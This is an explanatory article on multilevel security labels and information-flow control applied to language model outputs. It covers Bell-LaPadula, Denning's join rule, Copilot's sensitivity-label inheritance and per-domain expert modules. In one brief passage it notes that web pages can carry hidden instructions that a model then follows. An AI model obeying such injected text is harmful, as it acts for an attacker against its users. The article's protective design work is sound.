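# Multilevel security and information-flow labels for language model outputs

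## Security labels, clearances and the parts of a language model

Multilevel security allows people with different access rights to share one computer system. Every piece of data carries a label that specifies who may receive it, and the system lets information move only to people, programs and files cleared for that label. The US military and its contractors developed the idea in the 1970s for shared mainframes. The same problem arises with language models. A company may train a model on its internal files, or have the model search them to answer a question, and a single answer may then draw on a payroll table, a memo about a merger and a public web page. One way to decide who may read that answer is to compute a label for it from the labels of everything that influenced it, using vocabulary from the earlier work on mainframes.

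### One machine, several clearances

The problem arose with time-sharing, when many people began to use one mainframe at the same time. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) considered a common database that many users work on concurrently, with classifications on both the users and the data. They drew on ideas in working notes that Schell, Downey, Popek and others had put together at the US Air Force between August and November 1972.

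Classified documents were easier to protect on paper. Anyone with access to a safe must hold a clearance for every document in it, as Landwehr (1981) points out in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, and colleagues are likely to notice a stranger going through the contents. A pencil used to edit a document cannot secretly copy it. On a shared computer, people with different clearances use the same store of files. Someone else has usually written the programs that display and edit those files, and may have included a step that secretly copies them.

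The crude remedy is to admit only people cleared to read the most sensitive information on the machine. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the example of the Pentagon's World Wide Military Command and Control System. The system turned out to be vulnerable to malicious programs, so only people with a Top Secret clearance could use it, even for work that didn't otherwise require one. Multilevel security was meant to make such restrictions unnecessary.

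### Levels, compartments and dominance

A label has two parts. The first is a level, which ranks how sensitive the information is. The military levels are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. According to *Multilevel Security*, the original idea was that disclosing Secret information could cause deaths and disclosing Top Secret information could cause many deaths. A clearance is the highest label a person or program may read. In the United States, a Secret clearance involves a check of FBI fingerprint files, and a Top Secret clearance also involves a check of the previous five to fifteen years of employment.

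Levels alone are too coarse, since few people with a Secret clearance need every Secret document. The second part of a label is therefore a set of compartments. A compartment is a named body of information open only to people who need it, whatever their level. Landwehr's example is NUCLEAR, which covers everything about nuclear weapons. Older papers often call compartments "categories". A document can belong to several compartments, and a reader must hold clearances for all of them.

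Dominance is the rule for comparing two labels. Write a label as a pair, a level and a set of compartments. Then

(a, C) dominates (b, D) if and only if a ≥ b and C contains every member of D.

A person may read a document if the person's clearance dominates the document's label.

A personnel database might have two levels, Confidential and Secret, and two compartments, Salary and Medical. Each level can be combined with neither compartment, either one, or both, which gives eight labels. Confidential with no compartments is the lowest label, and every other label dominates it. Secret with both compartments is the highest. Some pairs in between have no ranking. A company doctor cleared for Secret {Medical} cannot read a payslip labeled Confidential {Salary}, although the doctor's level is higher. A payroll clerk cleared for Confidential {Salary} cannot read the doctor's files either.

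| First label | Second label | Which dominates | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret {Medical} | Confidential {Medical} | the first | Secret {Medical} |
| Secret { } | Confidential {Salary} | neither | Secret {Salary} |
| Confidential {Medical} | Confidential {Salary} | neither | Confidential {Medical, Salary} |
| Secret {Medical} | Confidential {Salary} | neither | Secret {Medical, Salary} |

The last column holds the join, which is the least label that dominates both labels. It has the higher of the two levels and the union of their compartments. A document that quotes both the doctor's file and the payslip should carry the join of their labels, so neither the doctor nor the clerk can read it. Any two labels also have a meet, the greatest label that both dominate, which has the lower level and only the shared compartments. An ordered set in which every pair of elements has a join and a meet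 is called a lattice.

Each new compartment doubles the number of possible labels in a lattice of this kind, but most of the labels go unused. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, cites a lattice drawn from common military practice with four levels and eight compartments. It has 1,024 possible labels, of which 21 were in use.

### No reading up, no writing down

The Bell-LaPadula model attaches labels to running programs as well as to files. A program runs on behalf of some person, at a label no higher than that person's clearance, and two rules govern it:

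- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- **No writing down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

The technical names are the simple security property and the *-property (pronounced "star-property"). The first applies the old rule for paper documents to computers. The second guards against malicious programs, which Sandhu illustrates with an example. Tom lets Dick read a file called PRIVATE, but not Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that works normally but also, without Dick noticing, copies PRIVATE into a new file and gives Harry permission to read it. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this, because the editor runs with Dick's permissions and Dick can share any file he creates. Such a program is called a Trojan horse.

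With labels added, PRIVATE is Secret, Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances, and Harry's clearance is Unclassified. The ban on reading up stops Harry from reading PRIVATE, but it would not stop him from reading an Unclassified copy. The ban on writing down stops the editor from making such a copy. The editor must run at Secret to open PRIVATE, and every file it then writes must be Secret or higher. If Dick runs it at Unclassified, it can write files that Harry can read but cannot open PRIVATE.

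The second rule applies to programs rather than people. Dick may write an Unclassified memo if he logs in at Unclassified, because his clearance rests on a judgment that he will keep Secret information out of the memo. Nobody has made that judgment about the editor. Sandhu argues that when no one knows what a program does with the data it reads, one must treat every possible flow of information as an actual one. That assumption matters a good deal for language models, because their workings are much harder to inspect than a text editor's.

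The rules have gaps. They separate information by label, so the trick would still work if Harry also held a Secret clearance. They cover files and similar shared objects, but a Secret program can also signal to an Unclassified one by taking up and releasing a lot of memory in a pattern. According to Sandhu, such covert channels can carry up to several million bits per second on a system that does nothing to limit them. The rules also assume that labels don't change. The computer scientist John McLean made this point with an imaginary System Z, described in *Multilevel Security*, in which a user can ask the administrator to temporarily declassify any file. Everyone in System Z can therefore read everything without breaking either rule. The usual fix is to add a condition called tranquility, under which labels either never change while the system runs or never change in a way that violates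 the policy.

Following the second rule strictly would also make some ordinary work impossible, such as cutting a Top Secret report down to a Secret one. The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) therefore exempted programs from the rule if someone first showed that they would not leak information. Most practical systems have needed such exemptions.

Labels can also protect data from corruption. Kenneth Biba proposed integrity labels, which rank data by how trustworthy it is, and reversed both secrecy rules, so a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. An answer built from an audited ledger and an anonymous forum post has only the integrity of the forum post. If one label served for both secrecy and integrity, the two sets of rules would together limit each program to files with exactly its own label, so systems keep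 two separate labels. Sandhu shows that the pair forms a single lattice if the integrity ranking is inverted, with low integrity at the top, and reports that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military worked this way. Integrity matters for language models because a web page can contain hidden instructions that a model then follows. Several of the systems described later track both kinds of label.

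### Labels that follow the data

Bell-LaPadula controls which program may open which file. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addresses what happens to the information after that. In Denning's model, information flows from a to b whenever information associated with a affects the value of b, where a and b can be files or single variables inside a program. Every value has a label, and the central rule is that a result's label is the join of the labels of its inputs, so the label of f(a, b, c) is the join of the labels of a, b and c.

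Denning uses consistency to derive the rule that a result's label is the join of its inputs' labels. If a policy let the sum a + b flow to a file but did not let a flow there, a program could set b to zero, and the sum written to the file would equal a. The label of a result must therefore dominate the label of each input. It need not be any higher than that requires. If a and b may each flow to files with some label C, a program could copy them into two such files and multiply the copies. The product would contain information from both and would already be at C, so there is no reason to require a higher label. The label of a result is therefore the lowest one that dominates the labels of all the inputs, which is the definition of the join.

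The rule does not depend on what the function f does. A program that multiplies a secret number by zero produces zero, and the zero carries the secret's label. Denning argues that this loses no generality, since a suitable set of processes under the fixed rule can simulate a rule that varies with the function. Applied directly, though, the fixed rule can give a result a more restrictive label than its content requires, even after a single operation.

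The system can enforce the rule in two ways. If the destination has a fixed label, the system checks that this label dominates the join and refuses the operation if it does not. If the destination's label can change, the system raises it to the join. A practical system needs both. Users must have fixed labels because otherwise, as Denning remarks, an Unclassified user could raise his own clearance by reading Top Secret data. A language model's output suits a changeable label because the output does not exist until the model produces it. The system computes the output's label and then compares it with the fixed clearance of the person who asked.

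### Explicit and implicit flows

Copying is only one of the ways in which information moves. Take this program, in which c is some number other than zero:

```
b := c
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

The first line causes an explicit flow from c to b, because the program copies the data, and a label can travel with it. The second line copies nothing from a, but anyone who reads b afterward can tell whether a was zero, because b is zero exactly when a was zero. This is an implicit flow, in which information moves because data affected a choice. It happens whether or not the program carries out the assignment on the second line. When a is 5, the computer skips the assignment, and skipping it reveals that a is not zero.

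This makes implicit flows hard to catch by watching a program run. A natural mechanism would raise the label of b whenever a choice based on a leads to a change in b. Denning shows the mechanism failing on a short program that she credits to J. S. Fenton, where a is a secret that is either true or false:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the computer skips the second line. The variable c stays false and keeps the lowest label, so the third line sets b to true based on a test that appears to involve nothing secret. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and raises its label, but the computer then skips the third line, and b stays false with the lowest label. Either way, b ends up equal to a and keeps the lowest label, so the program has copied a secret into a variable that anyone may read.

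Denning's own fix is to examine the program before it runs, find every variable that a choice could change, and raise the labels of all of them whichever way the choice goes. The Bell-LaPadula rules provide a coarser method that works even without a program text with visible branches. They give the whole running program a single label, which must dominate the labels of everything the program reads and be dominated by the labels of everything it writes. Information can pass from a to b only if the labels permit it, so the method catches both explicit and implicit flows. However, it also treats harmless results the same way as secret ones. This problem is worse in systems that use a high-water mark, where a program's label can rise as it opens files but never falls.

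### Noninterference

Labels and rules serve a goal that *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines without mentioning files or flows. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with its commands affects what the second group can see.

To state this exactly, consider a machine that starts in a known state and receives a sequence w of commands from various users. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the sequence, and purge(w) for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with u if

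out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u) for every possible sequence w.

A multilevel system must satisfy one such condition for every label x. Users whose clearances x does not dominate must not interfere with users whose clearances x does dominate. Because the condition uses dominance rather than rank, it also covers compartments. In the personnel database, for example, the doctor must not affect what the payroll clerk sees.

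Applied to data, noninterference means that nothing above a reader's clearance affects what the reader sees. This definition works as a test. The two-line program produces different values of b when a is 0 and when a is 5, so it fails for any reader who may see b but not a. The test does not require knowing whether the flow was explicit or implicit. The program that multiplies a secret by zero passes, even though the join rule gives its output the secret's label. A label can therefore forbid the release of a safe output, which causes much of the difficulty with labels on language model outputs.

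Goguen and Meseguer set aside the problem of readers who infer forbidden facts from information they are allowed to have. Their definition of noninterference also compares different sequences of commands from a fixed starting state, so it does not cover secrets that the machine holds before the first command. A trained language model has already absorbed its training data before it receives any command, so a version of noninterference for trained models has to vary the training data instead of the commands.

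### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the program again until the answer is complete. Information can enter an answer through several parts of the system, and some are easier to label than others.

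The **base weights** are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that the main training run sets. Developers usually train on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Each document changes many weights slightly, and nobody can later identify which weights hold a given document. Under the join rule, the base weights can therefore have only one label, the join of the labels on all the training documents, so a single Secret file makes the whole model at least Secret.

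An **adapter** is a small set of weights added to a shared base model to change its behavior. The developer freezes the base weights and trains only the added ones on particular data. In low-rank adaptation, a common design, a layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead of by its original large matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536. An operator can attach the adapter for one request and leave it off for the next. The adapter's training data influences only the adapter, which is stored in a separate file and can have its own label.

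An **expert** is a module of a model that runs for only some inputs, and the **gate** is the function that chooses which experts or adapters handle an input. The gate computes a weight for each expert and sets all but a few to zero. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the remaining experts' outputs. In most large commercial models the experts train together on the same data, so no expert corresponds to a particular set of documents. A designer who wants labels has to train each expert only on its own compartment's data. An expert's contribution to the answer is an explicit flow from its training data. The gate acts like the "if" in the two-line program, so its choice of expert is an implicit flow from everything used to make that choice, including the gate's own training data.

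The **context** is all the text a model is given for one answer: the operator's instructions, the user's question, earlier messages and the results of any tools. It often includes **retrieved documents**, which a search program has picked from a store because they seem relevant to the question. These are the easiest parts to label, since they come from a file system or database that may already record who can read them. Their influence on the answer is harder to trace. In the standard design, the computation of each new token can draw on every token before it, so any sentence in the context might influence any word of the answer. The model also has no program text with visible branches that an analyst could inspect to rule out some of these flows.

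Retrieval also requires choosing whether to filter documents by clearance before or after ranking them. If the search program ranks every document in the store, keeps the best five, and only then removes those the reader is not cleared for, a reader who receives three documents can infer that two others matched the question, even though none of their text reached the model.

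## How an output inherits the labels of its sources

Once every part of a language model has a label, a system can use Denning's rule to label the model's answer with the join of the labels of everything that went into the model. This method is called conservative propagation.

### The formula

Write L(x) for the label of x and ⊔ for the join. Suppose a user sends a prompt p, and the context also holds documents d₁ to dₙ and earlier messages m₁ to mₖ. The active adapters or experts are e₁ to eⱼ, and the base weights are W. Then

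L(output) = L(p) ⊔ L(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(dₙ) ⊔ L(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(mₖ) ⊔ L(e₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(eⱼ) ⊔ L(W).

Each term is in the formula because that input can change the words of the answer.

The prompt holds the user's question and the operator's instructions. Users often paste text into a question, and the answer may repeat it. Software cannot easily tell how sensitive this text is, so a cautious system gives the prompt the label at which the user logged in. A more permissive system lets users label their own prompts, much as the Bell-LaPadula model assumes that a person will keep Secret information out of an Unclassified memo.

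A document can influence an answer that quotes none of it. If a memo reports that a trial failed, the model may answer "no" instead of "yes", and comparing the two texts would not reveal the memo's influence. The formula therefore includes every document in the context, whether or not the answer quotes it.

Earlier messages need their own term because they can stay in the context after their source documents are removed. Suppose the model summarizes a Secret memo, the system drops the memo from the context to save space, and the user asks a second question. The second answer can still draw on the summary. Unless the system stored a label with the summary when the model wrote it, nothing in the context would show that the summary came from a Secret memo.

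An adapter's weights are computed from its training documents, so its label is the join of their labels. The formula leaves out any adapter that the operator leaves off and any expert to which the gate gives a weight of zero, because they add nothing to the layer's output. The choice of which ones to run can carry information too, though. If the gate chooses experts again for every token, as many do, the formula must include each expert that ran for any token of the context or the answer.

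Base weights trained only on public documents have the lowest label, and joining that label with another leaves the other unchanged. Training them on even one Secret file would make every answer to every user at least Secret, so an organization that wants usable labels has good reason to keep its sensitive data in documents and adapters rather than in the base weights.

The model also computes each token from the tokens it has already produced, but these don't need their own term in the join. Their label is already the join of the same inputs, and joining a label with itself doesn't change it. The random numbers used to pick tokens don't need a term either, because they have no connection to anyone's data.

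The formula gives a form of noninterference. A clearance that dominates the output's label also dominates the label of every input, so a reader cleared to see the output is also cleared to see everything that went into it. This holds only when the selection of inputs is fixed, so a search program that ranks documents before filtering them by clearance can violate noninterference.

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to inspect the answer or the inside of the model. With four levels and eight compartments, a label fits in ten bits, and a join takes one comparison and a bitwise "or". Unless a gate picks experts during the run, the system can compute the label before the model produces a word and refuse a request whose answer would have too high a label for the person asking.

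### Two compartments in a laboratory

A laboratory does research for two client companies and keeps each client's data in its own compartment, A or B. All 40 staff are cleared to the Confidential level. Twelve hold compartment A and nine hold B, with the three who hold both counted in each figure. The laboratory runs a public base model with an adapter trained on the notebooks from project A. A chemist who works on both projects asks which solvent to use for the next batch and marks her question Public. The search program finds a memo from project B and adds it to the context.

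| Item | Label | Staff who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Public { } | 40 |
| Base weights | Public { } | 40 |
| Adapter trained on A's notebooks | Confidential {A} | 12 |
| Memo from B | Confidential {B} | 9 |
| Answer | Confidential {A, B} | 3 |

The two Public inputs do not affect the answer's label, which is the join of Confidential {A} and Confidential {B}, or Confidential {A, B}. The nine people who work only on A cannot read the answer because it may paraphrase the memo, and the six who work only on B cannot read it because it may repeat something from the notebooks. Both groups are excluded even if the answer names a solvent that any textbook would recommend.

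The compartments combine by union and the permitted readers by intersection. To see that these are the same operation, write R(x) for the set of people whose clearance dominates label x. For any two labels x and y,

R(x ⊔ y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

A person is cleared for the join exactly when they are cleared for both labels, because the join dominates both and is the least label that does. In the laboratory, the join of {A} and {B} is {A, B}. Twelve people are cleared for A and nine for B, and the three who are cleared for both are the ones cleared for {A, B}.

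A system could therefore store a list of permitted readers with each item and intersect the lists instead of combining labels. The two methods give the same answers until the staff changes. Someone new who joins both projects can immediately read an item labeled Confidential {A, B}, but would be missing from a list saved last month.

Adding an input can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it. A second memo from B would leave the set unchanged. A document from a third compartment would limit it to those of the three readers who are also cleared for that compartment, possibly none. If the two clients were competitors and the laboratory barred its staff from working for both, even the first answer would have no permitted reader.

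A system can ensure that the person asking may read the answer by checking their clearance against each input's label before the model runs. If the chemist's clearance dominates every input's label, it also dominates the join of those labels, which is the answer's label. That label then governs later uses of the answer, such as whether she may email it to a colleague on project A or whether a later search may retrieve it for someone else.

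### How people mark derived documents

People who write documents from classified sources follow a similar rule, known in the United States as derivative classification. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows people to summarize or extract classified information without authority to classify information themselves, provided they carry the sources' markings forward to the new document. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), give a document the highest level of any portion of it, so a document with Secret and Confidential paragraphs is Secret overall.

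The writer combines declassification dates in the same way, by taking the longest period among the sources. If one source is Secret until 2030 and another is Confidential until 2040, a document that uses both is Secret until 2040. This label is stricter than either source's label, as the join of two labels always is when neither outranks the other. The writer must also list the sources on the document or in an attachment, so that a later reviewer can check the marking.

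Under the human rule, a document's label depends on what the document contains. An analyst who has read a Top Secret report can still write an unclassified page from newspapers, because the government trusts the analyst to know which information came from where. Conservative propagation has to label an output by what the system put into the model, since nobody can say with confidence what the model took from each input. Obama's order requires an official with significant doubt about the right level for new information to choose the lower one, while conservative propagation treats any input that might have influenced the answer as if it had.

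The Code of Federal Regulations comes closer to the formula in its rules for database queries. If some mechanism can determine the actual markings of a query's results, the output must carry them. Otherwise, the output by default carries the highest level of anything in the database, with a warning that the page may contain information at lower levels. Nobody may use such a page as a source for marking another document. A language model's answer is much like such a page, and the same ban is a sensible precaution there too, because it stops an uncertain label from spreading to later documents. The rules for email also resemble the formula's treatment of earlier messages, because a reply must carry markings for the entire string of messages and attachments below it.

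Writers must also mark each portion of a document, usually each paragraph, with a symbol such as (S) for Secret or (U) for Unclassified. A Secret paragraph makes the whole document Secret but doesn't change the markings on other paragraphs. A document can also be classified higher than any of its portions, when unclassified facts reveal something classified in combination. Portion marking records which text requires each restriction, so someone who later needs only a paragraph marked (U) can copy it with that marking, and the new document starts as Unclassified instead of Secret.

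Conservative propagation gives every paragraph of an answer the same label, because any token can draw on the whole context. Two paragraphs can get different labels only if the model writes them in separate runs with different inputs.

Paragraph marks are more useful on inputs than on outputs. Retrieval systems commonly cut documents into short passages and put only the best matches into the context. If the search program retrieves only a paragraph marked Public from the memo from B, the memo contributes Public to the join. The chemist's answer is then Confidential {A}, and twelve people may read it instead of three. A system that stores one label per file would have labeled the same passage Confidential {B}.

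### Inherited labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A simpler version of the rule is already in wide use. Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts and summarizes text inside Microsoft's office programs, using files and email that the user has permission to open. Many organizations tag those files with sensitivity labels, which administrators define in Microsoft Purview. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* lists Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential among its examples. A label may encrypt a file so that only certain people can open it, add a watermark, or just record how sensitive the content is.

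When Copilot creates new content from labeled files, the content takes the label with the highest priority among them. In Microsoft's example, a proposal drafted from a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential competitive brief is labeled Highly Confidential. If the destination file already has a label, even one a person chose by hand, the inherited label replaces it only if the inherited label has higher priority.

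Copilot also checks the user's rights to a source before using it. If a label encrypts a file, the user needs the right to copy text from it as well as the right to view it. If the user can only view the file, Copilot offers a link to it but does not summarize it.

Microsoft's training material on Copilot lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as the programs in which content inherits labels. Microsoft lists the same three for Copilot Cowork, the version for long, multi-step tasks. Another Microsoft training unit, *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, conflicts with this. It describes content in Word and Excel as taking the open file's label, and users in Outlook as choosing a label by hand. An organization that relies on inheritance would do well to test it in each program.

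The coverage widened during 2026. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026), Microsoft's July 1 release notes announced that Copilot now labels the files it generates with the highest label in the source data they reference. Collab365 Spaces says users previously had to remember to protect such files themselves. Since inheritance in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook was already documented, the change probably concerned whole files that Copilot generates on request. In a November 17 announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Microsoft said that people could create Office documents, including Excel spreadsheets, directly in the Copilot app, and promised that every such file would inherit sensitivity labels from the start.

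Sometimes Copilot cannot apply the inherited label. The destination may be read-only or have encryption that the user has no right to change, or administrators may not have made the label available to that user. Microsoft says that Copilot then does not add the text to the destination. This is the cautious choice, since a failure produces no file instead of an unprotected one. According to Collab365 Spaces, the July release notes describe a notification to the user if labeling fails before the file is shared or stored. It is unclear whether Copilot also withholds the file. A notification alone would be weaker protection, because the user could ignore it.

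Several kinds of input do not affect the output's label. Sensitivity labels do not apply to prompts, so text that a user pastes into a question has no effect. A label on a whole Teams workspace does not pass to the messages in it, so a summary of a channel in a Confidential team has no label to inherit. Microsoft also excludes the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, and the labels on external data that Copilot receives through plugins. Copilot therefore applies the formula to only some of the documents, taking their highest label, and leaves out the prompt.

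Copilot's answers can also reach people who could not open the sources. The Channel Agent assistant answers questions in a Teams channel, where every member can read the reply, but it checks only the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft warns that person of the risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. The intersection rule would instead require every member of the channel to be cleared for every source.

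Users of Cowork can replace an inherited label, or remove it if their organization does not require labels. Administrators can require a written reason when someone lowers a label. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a program's user cannot lower a label, because a Trojan horse running with the user's permissions could then lower it too.

### Why the highest priority can differ from the join

Under Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs*, an output inherits the "most restrictive label" among its sources and gets at least as much protection as the most sensitive input. Both statements are correct if the labels are ordered in levels, so that everyone who may read a file at one level may also read everything below it. The join of two labels is then the higher one. For example, an organization gets the join by following this rule if it uses only Public, General,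 Confidential and Highly Confidential, with fewer readers at each level.

Choosing the higher of two labels fails when the labels have compartments, because the join of Confidential {A} and Confidential {B} is Confidential {A, B}, which is neither of the originals. Suppose the laboratory creates a label called Project A, which encrypts files for the twelve people on that project, and a label called Project B for the nine people on the other. Administrators rank all labels by priority in a single list. If Project B ranks higher, a report that Copilot drafts from both projects' files gets the label Project B. Nine people can then open the report, including six who have no clearance for A. If Project A ranks higher, twelve people can open it, including nine who have no clearance for B.

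Microsoft documents the rules that lead to this result. A file can have only one sensitivity label from its organization, and Copilot selects the label with the highest priority, which is "typically" the most restrictive. Microsoft does not discuss two labels that each exclude people the other admits, so the loss of one restriction follows from its rules but is not something it reports. The chemist who asked for the report has access to both projects, so the harm comes later, when she saves the file in a shared folder and a colleague on project B opens it.

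The American rules for paper documents avoid the problem because a document can carry several markings at once. Many agencies mark both a document's classification level and who may receive it, and a writer who uses two sources can keep the restrictions of both.

The laboratory could create a third label, Projects A and B, open only to the three people on both projects, and give it higher priority than the other two. Copilot would still not apply it to the report, because it applies only labels that the sources already have. But Copilot never replaces an existing label with one of lower priority, so if the laboratory makes Projects A and B the default label of a document library for joint work, reports drafted in files from that library keep it.

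This works for a few combinations. Nine compartments can form 511 combinations of one or more, but Microsoft allows an organization at most 500 labels that encrypt files for specified people. The practical limit is much lower, since Microsoft has found that labels become noticeably less effective when users have more than five main labels or more than five sublabels under each. Few organizations would need every combination, but someone has to predict which ones will come up.

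Microsoft's encryption can also restrict a file to any set of people the user chooses when applying the label. A list of three names would express "both A and B" exactly. Copilot does not support label inheritance from files protected this way, and Microsoft blocks users from sending content from those files to a new document.

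## Keeping each compartment's training data in its own module

Moving sensitive training data out of the base weights keeps labels low only if each compartment's files change only that compartment's module. Choosing which modules to use for a question is harder than training them separately, because the choice itself can carry information.

### Why mixed weights carry every label

Mixed weights carry the join of all their training documents' labels because each step of training builds on the one before. The training program takes some text x and the current weights w, and computes a correction:

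new w = w − η · g(w, x)

Here g measures how the error on x changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. The new weights depend on both the old weights and the text, so under Denning's rule their label is L(w) ⊔ L(x). Labeling each weight separately doesn't help, because the update to each weight depends on the values of many others. A document that changes a few weights in one step can affect almost all of them in the next.

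Separating the weights after training is not a promising alternative. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's knowledge is spread across the whole network, so nobody can remove one group's knowledge without damaging general abilities. Another approach is unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it worse at a chosen subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied one such method to a model with 800 million weights, then trained the result on 512 passages from the suppressed subject, which restored most of the lost ability.

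The simple ways to avoid mixing compartments' training data all have drawbacks. A model trained only on public text needs no restrictions but does worse on an organization's own material. Training a model for every possible set of compartments would suit every reader, but ten compartments could require 1,024 models. With one model per compartment, a reader cleared for several compartments can use only one model at a time.

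### Noninterference for training data

In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023, revised 2024), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues introduced the idea of training a small module for each compartment and combining only the permitted ones for each question. Earlier modular language models were mostly meant to save computation. Tiwari and colleagues believed they were the first to define information flow control for what a model learns in its weights.

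They divide the training data D into security domains d₁ to dₘ, which correspond to compartments. Each user has an access policy a, the set of domains that the user may read. Write M_D(a, x) for the probabilities that a model trained on D assigns to every possible output, given the policy a and the input x. The model satisfies noninterference for that policy if

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every input x, whenever D and D′ agree on all the domains in a.

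This is Goguen and Meseguer's condition with training data in place of commands. If someone in the laboratory is cleared for project A but not B, replacing B's notebooks with any other text and training again must leave the probability of every possible answer to that person's questions unchanged. The definition compares probabilities, so the randomness in picking tokens doesn't matter, and it also covers when the model stops writing.

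Nobody can test this by training on every possible dataset, so the design has to guarantee it by keeping anything computed from a forbidden domain's data out of the calculation of the answer.

Differential privacy, a better-known protection, adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. It permits a small leak, and it limits what every reader can learn from the sensitive data, including readers cleared to see it. Protecting a whole domain takes far more noise than protecting one record. Tiwari and colleagues still consider differential privacy the better choice when there are millions of domains, such as one for each user of a service, because training that many modules would cost too much.

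### One expert per domain

The developers start with a model trained only on public data. They freeze its weights, insert a few small layers in each block of the network, and train those layers on a single domain. They repeat this from the same starting point for every other domain. The layers added for domain j are that domain's expert and have the label of dⱼ. The developers can add or delete an expert without retraining the rest.

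Tiwari and colleagues compared this design with four others, including retraining a full copy of the model for each domain. The full copies were the most accurate, but by at most 0.1%, and they needed far more storage.

The system runs only the k most relevant permitted experts, with k usually set to 3, because running all of them would be slow and experts trained on unrelated material can make an answer worse. An ordinary gate is trained on the entire training set, so data from forbidden domains would affect which permitted experts run. Tiwari and colleagues designed three gates to avoid this.

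**gate-known** relies on the user to name a question's domain. Before deployment, the developers test every expert on sample text from every domain and store the scores in a table. The gate looks up the row for the named domain, ignores experts the user may not access, and selects the k experts with the best scores from the rest. If the user names a forbidden domain, the system stops with an error.

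**gate-pairwise** needs no such hint. BERT, a public model that converts text into vectors, turns a sample of the user's text into 768 numbers. The developers have already used it to compute a vector for each domain. The gate measures how closely the text's vector points in the same direction as each permitted domain's vector, a quantity called cosine similarity and written φ. It then adds a bonus for size, because an expert with more training data sometimes does better even on less similar text:

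score of domain n = φₙ + λ × (training samples in n ÷ training samples in all permitted domains).

In most of the experiments, λ was 0.4.

**gate-cluster** speeds up the search when there are very many domains. Before deployment, it groups similar domains into clusters. For each question, it computes each cluster's center from the permitted domains alone, finds the center nearest the user's text, and scores only the permitted domains in that cluster.

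### Combining the chosen experts

Once the gate has picked the experts, the system can combine them in two ways. The first is to run them all and average their probabilities for the next token. Each expert's weight in the average depends on how well it has predicted the text so far:

weight of expert j = P(text so far | expert j) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all the chosen experts.

If three experts assign probabilities to the text so far in the ratio 6:3:1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights change as the text grows, and setting them requires no training.

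The second way is to average the experts' parameters, weighted by their gate scores, into one merged expert and run that. This takes one run instead of k, but gives worse results. With every domain permitted, averaging outputs reduced the error measure on text by 38%, while merging parameters reduced it by 29%.

In later work, Roland and colleagues still found that performance generally fell when they added several low-rank adapters together. One suspected cause is that the adapters change the model in overlapping directions. *PermDoRA* (2026), which merges the adapters a user may access into one, tested this explanation and found that making the changes orthogonal did not solve the problem.

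### Results on Reddit and GitHub

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design with GPT-2 on a year of comments from 50 Reddit forums, taken from the Pushshift archive, and with OPT on code from 79 GitHub repositories in five programming languages. All the data was public, and each forum or repository stood in for a security domain. They drew 500 random access policies for the text and 790 for the code.

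They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The public version of GPT-2 averaged 55.5 on the forums. Training one model on all 50 forums, with no access control, lowered that to 29.8.

| Permitted domains | Reduction in perplexity, text | Reduction in perplexity, code |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.5% | not stated |
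| All, in separate experts | 38% | 44–62% |
| All, in one mixed model | 48% | about 75% |

Separate experts thus gave most of the benefit of mixed training on text and somewhat less on code. Much of the gain remained even when the user had no access to the test text's domain, because experts trained on related forums partly made up for the missing expert.

The added delay was at most 1.9%, even with 10,000 domains. That figure assumes three processors running the three experts in parallel, so keeping the delay that low takes about three times the hardware. Each processor also used up to 13% more memory.

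The gates that choose experts by similarity first read 10,000 tokens of the user's text in the accuracy tests, but only 100 in the speed tests. Some forums could be recognized from 128 tokens, but others needed as many as 8,000. A short question may therefore bring a smaller gain than the reported one, unless the user names the domain.

GPT-2 and OPT are also old models. Roland and colleagues provide more recent evidence that separate training works on larger ones. They trained low-rank adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp on a base model trained on none of the four. At every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results closely matched those of models trained from scratch without the other subjects.

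### Why the cluster gate fails the definition

Only gate-known and gate-pairwise satisfy noninterference, although Tiwari and colleagues present all three gates as doing so. Each score that gate-known uses depends on one permitted expert and the named domain, and gate-pairwise uses only vectors and sizes from permitted domains. The third, gate-cluster, recomputes its centers from permitted domains to exclude the influence of forbidden ones, but it formed the clusters using all domains, so forbidden ones can still affect the choice.

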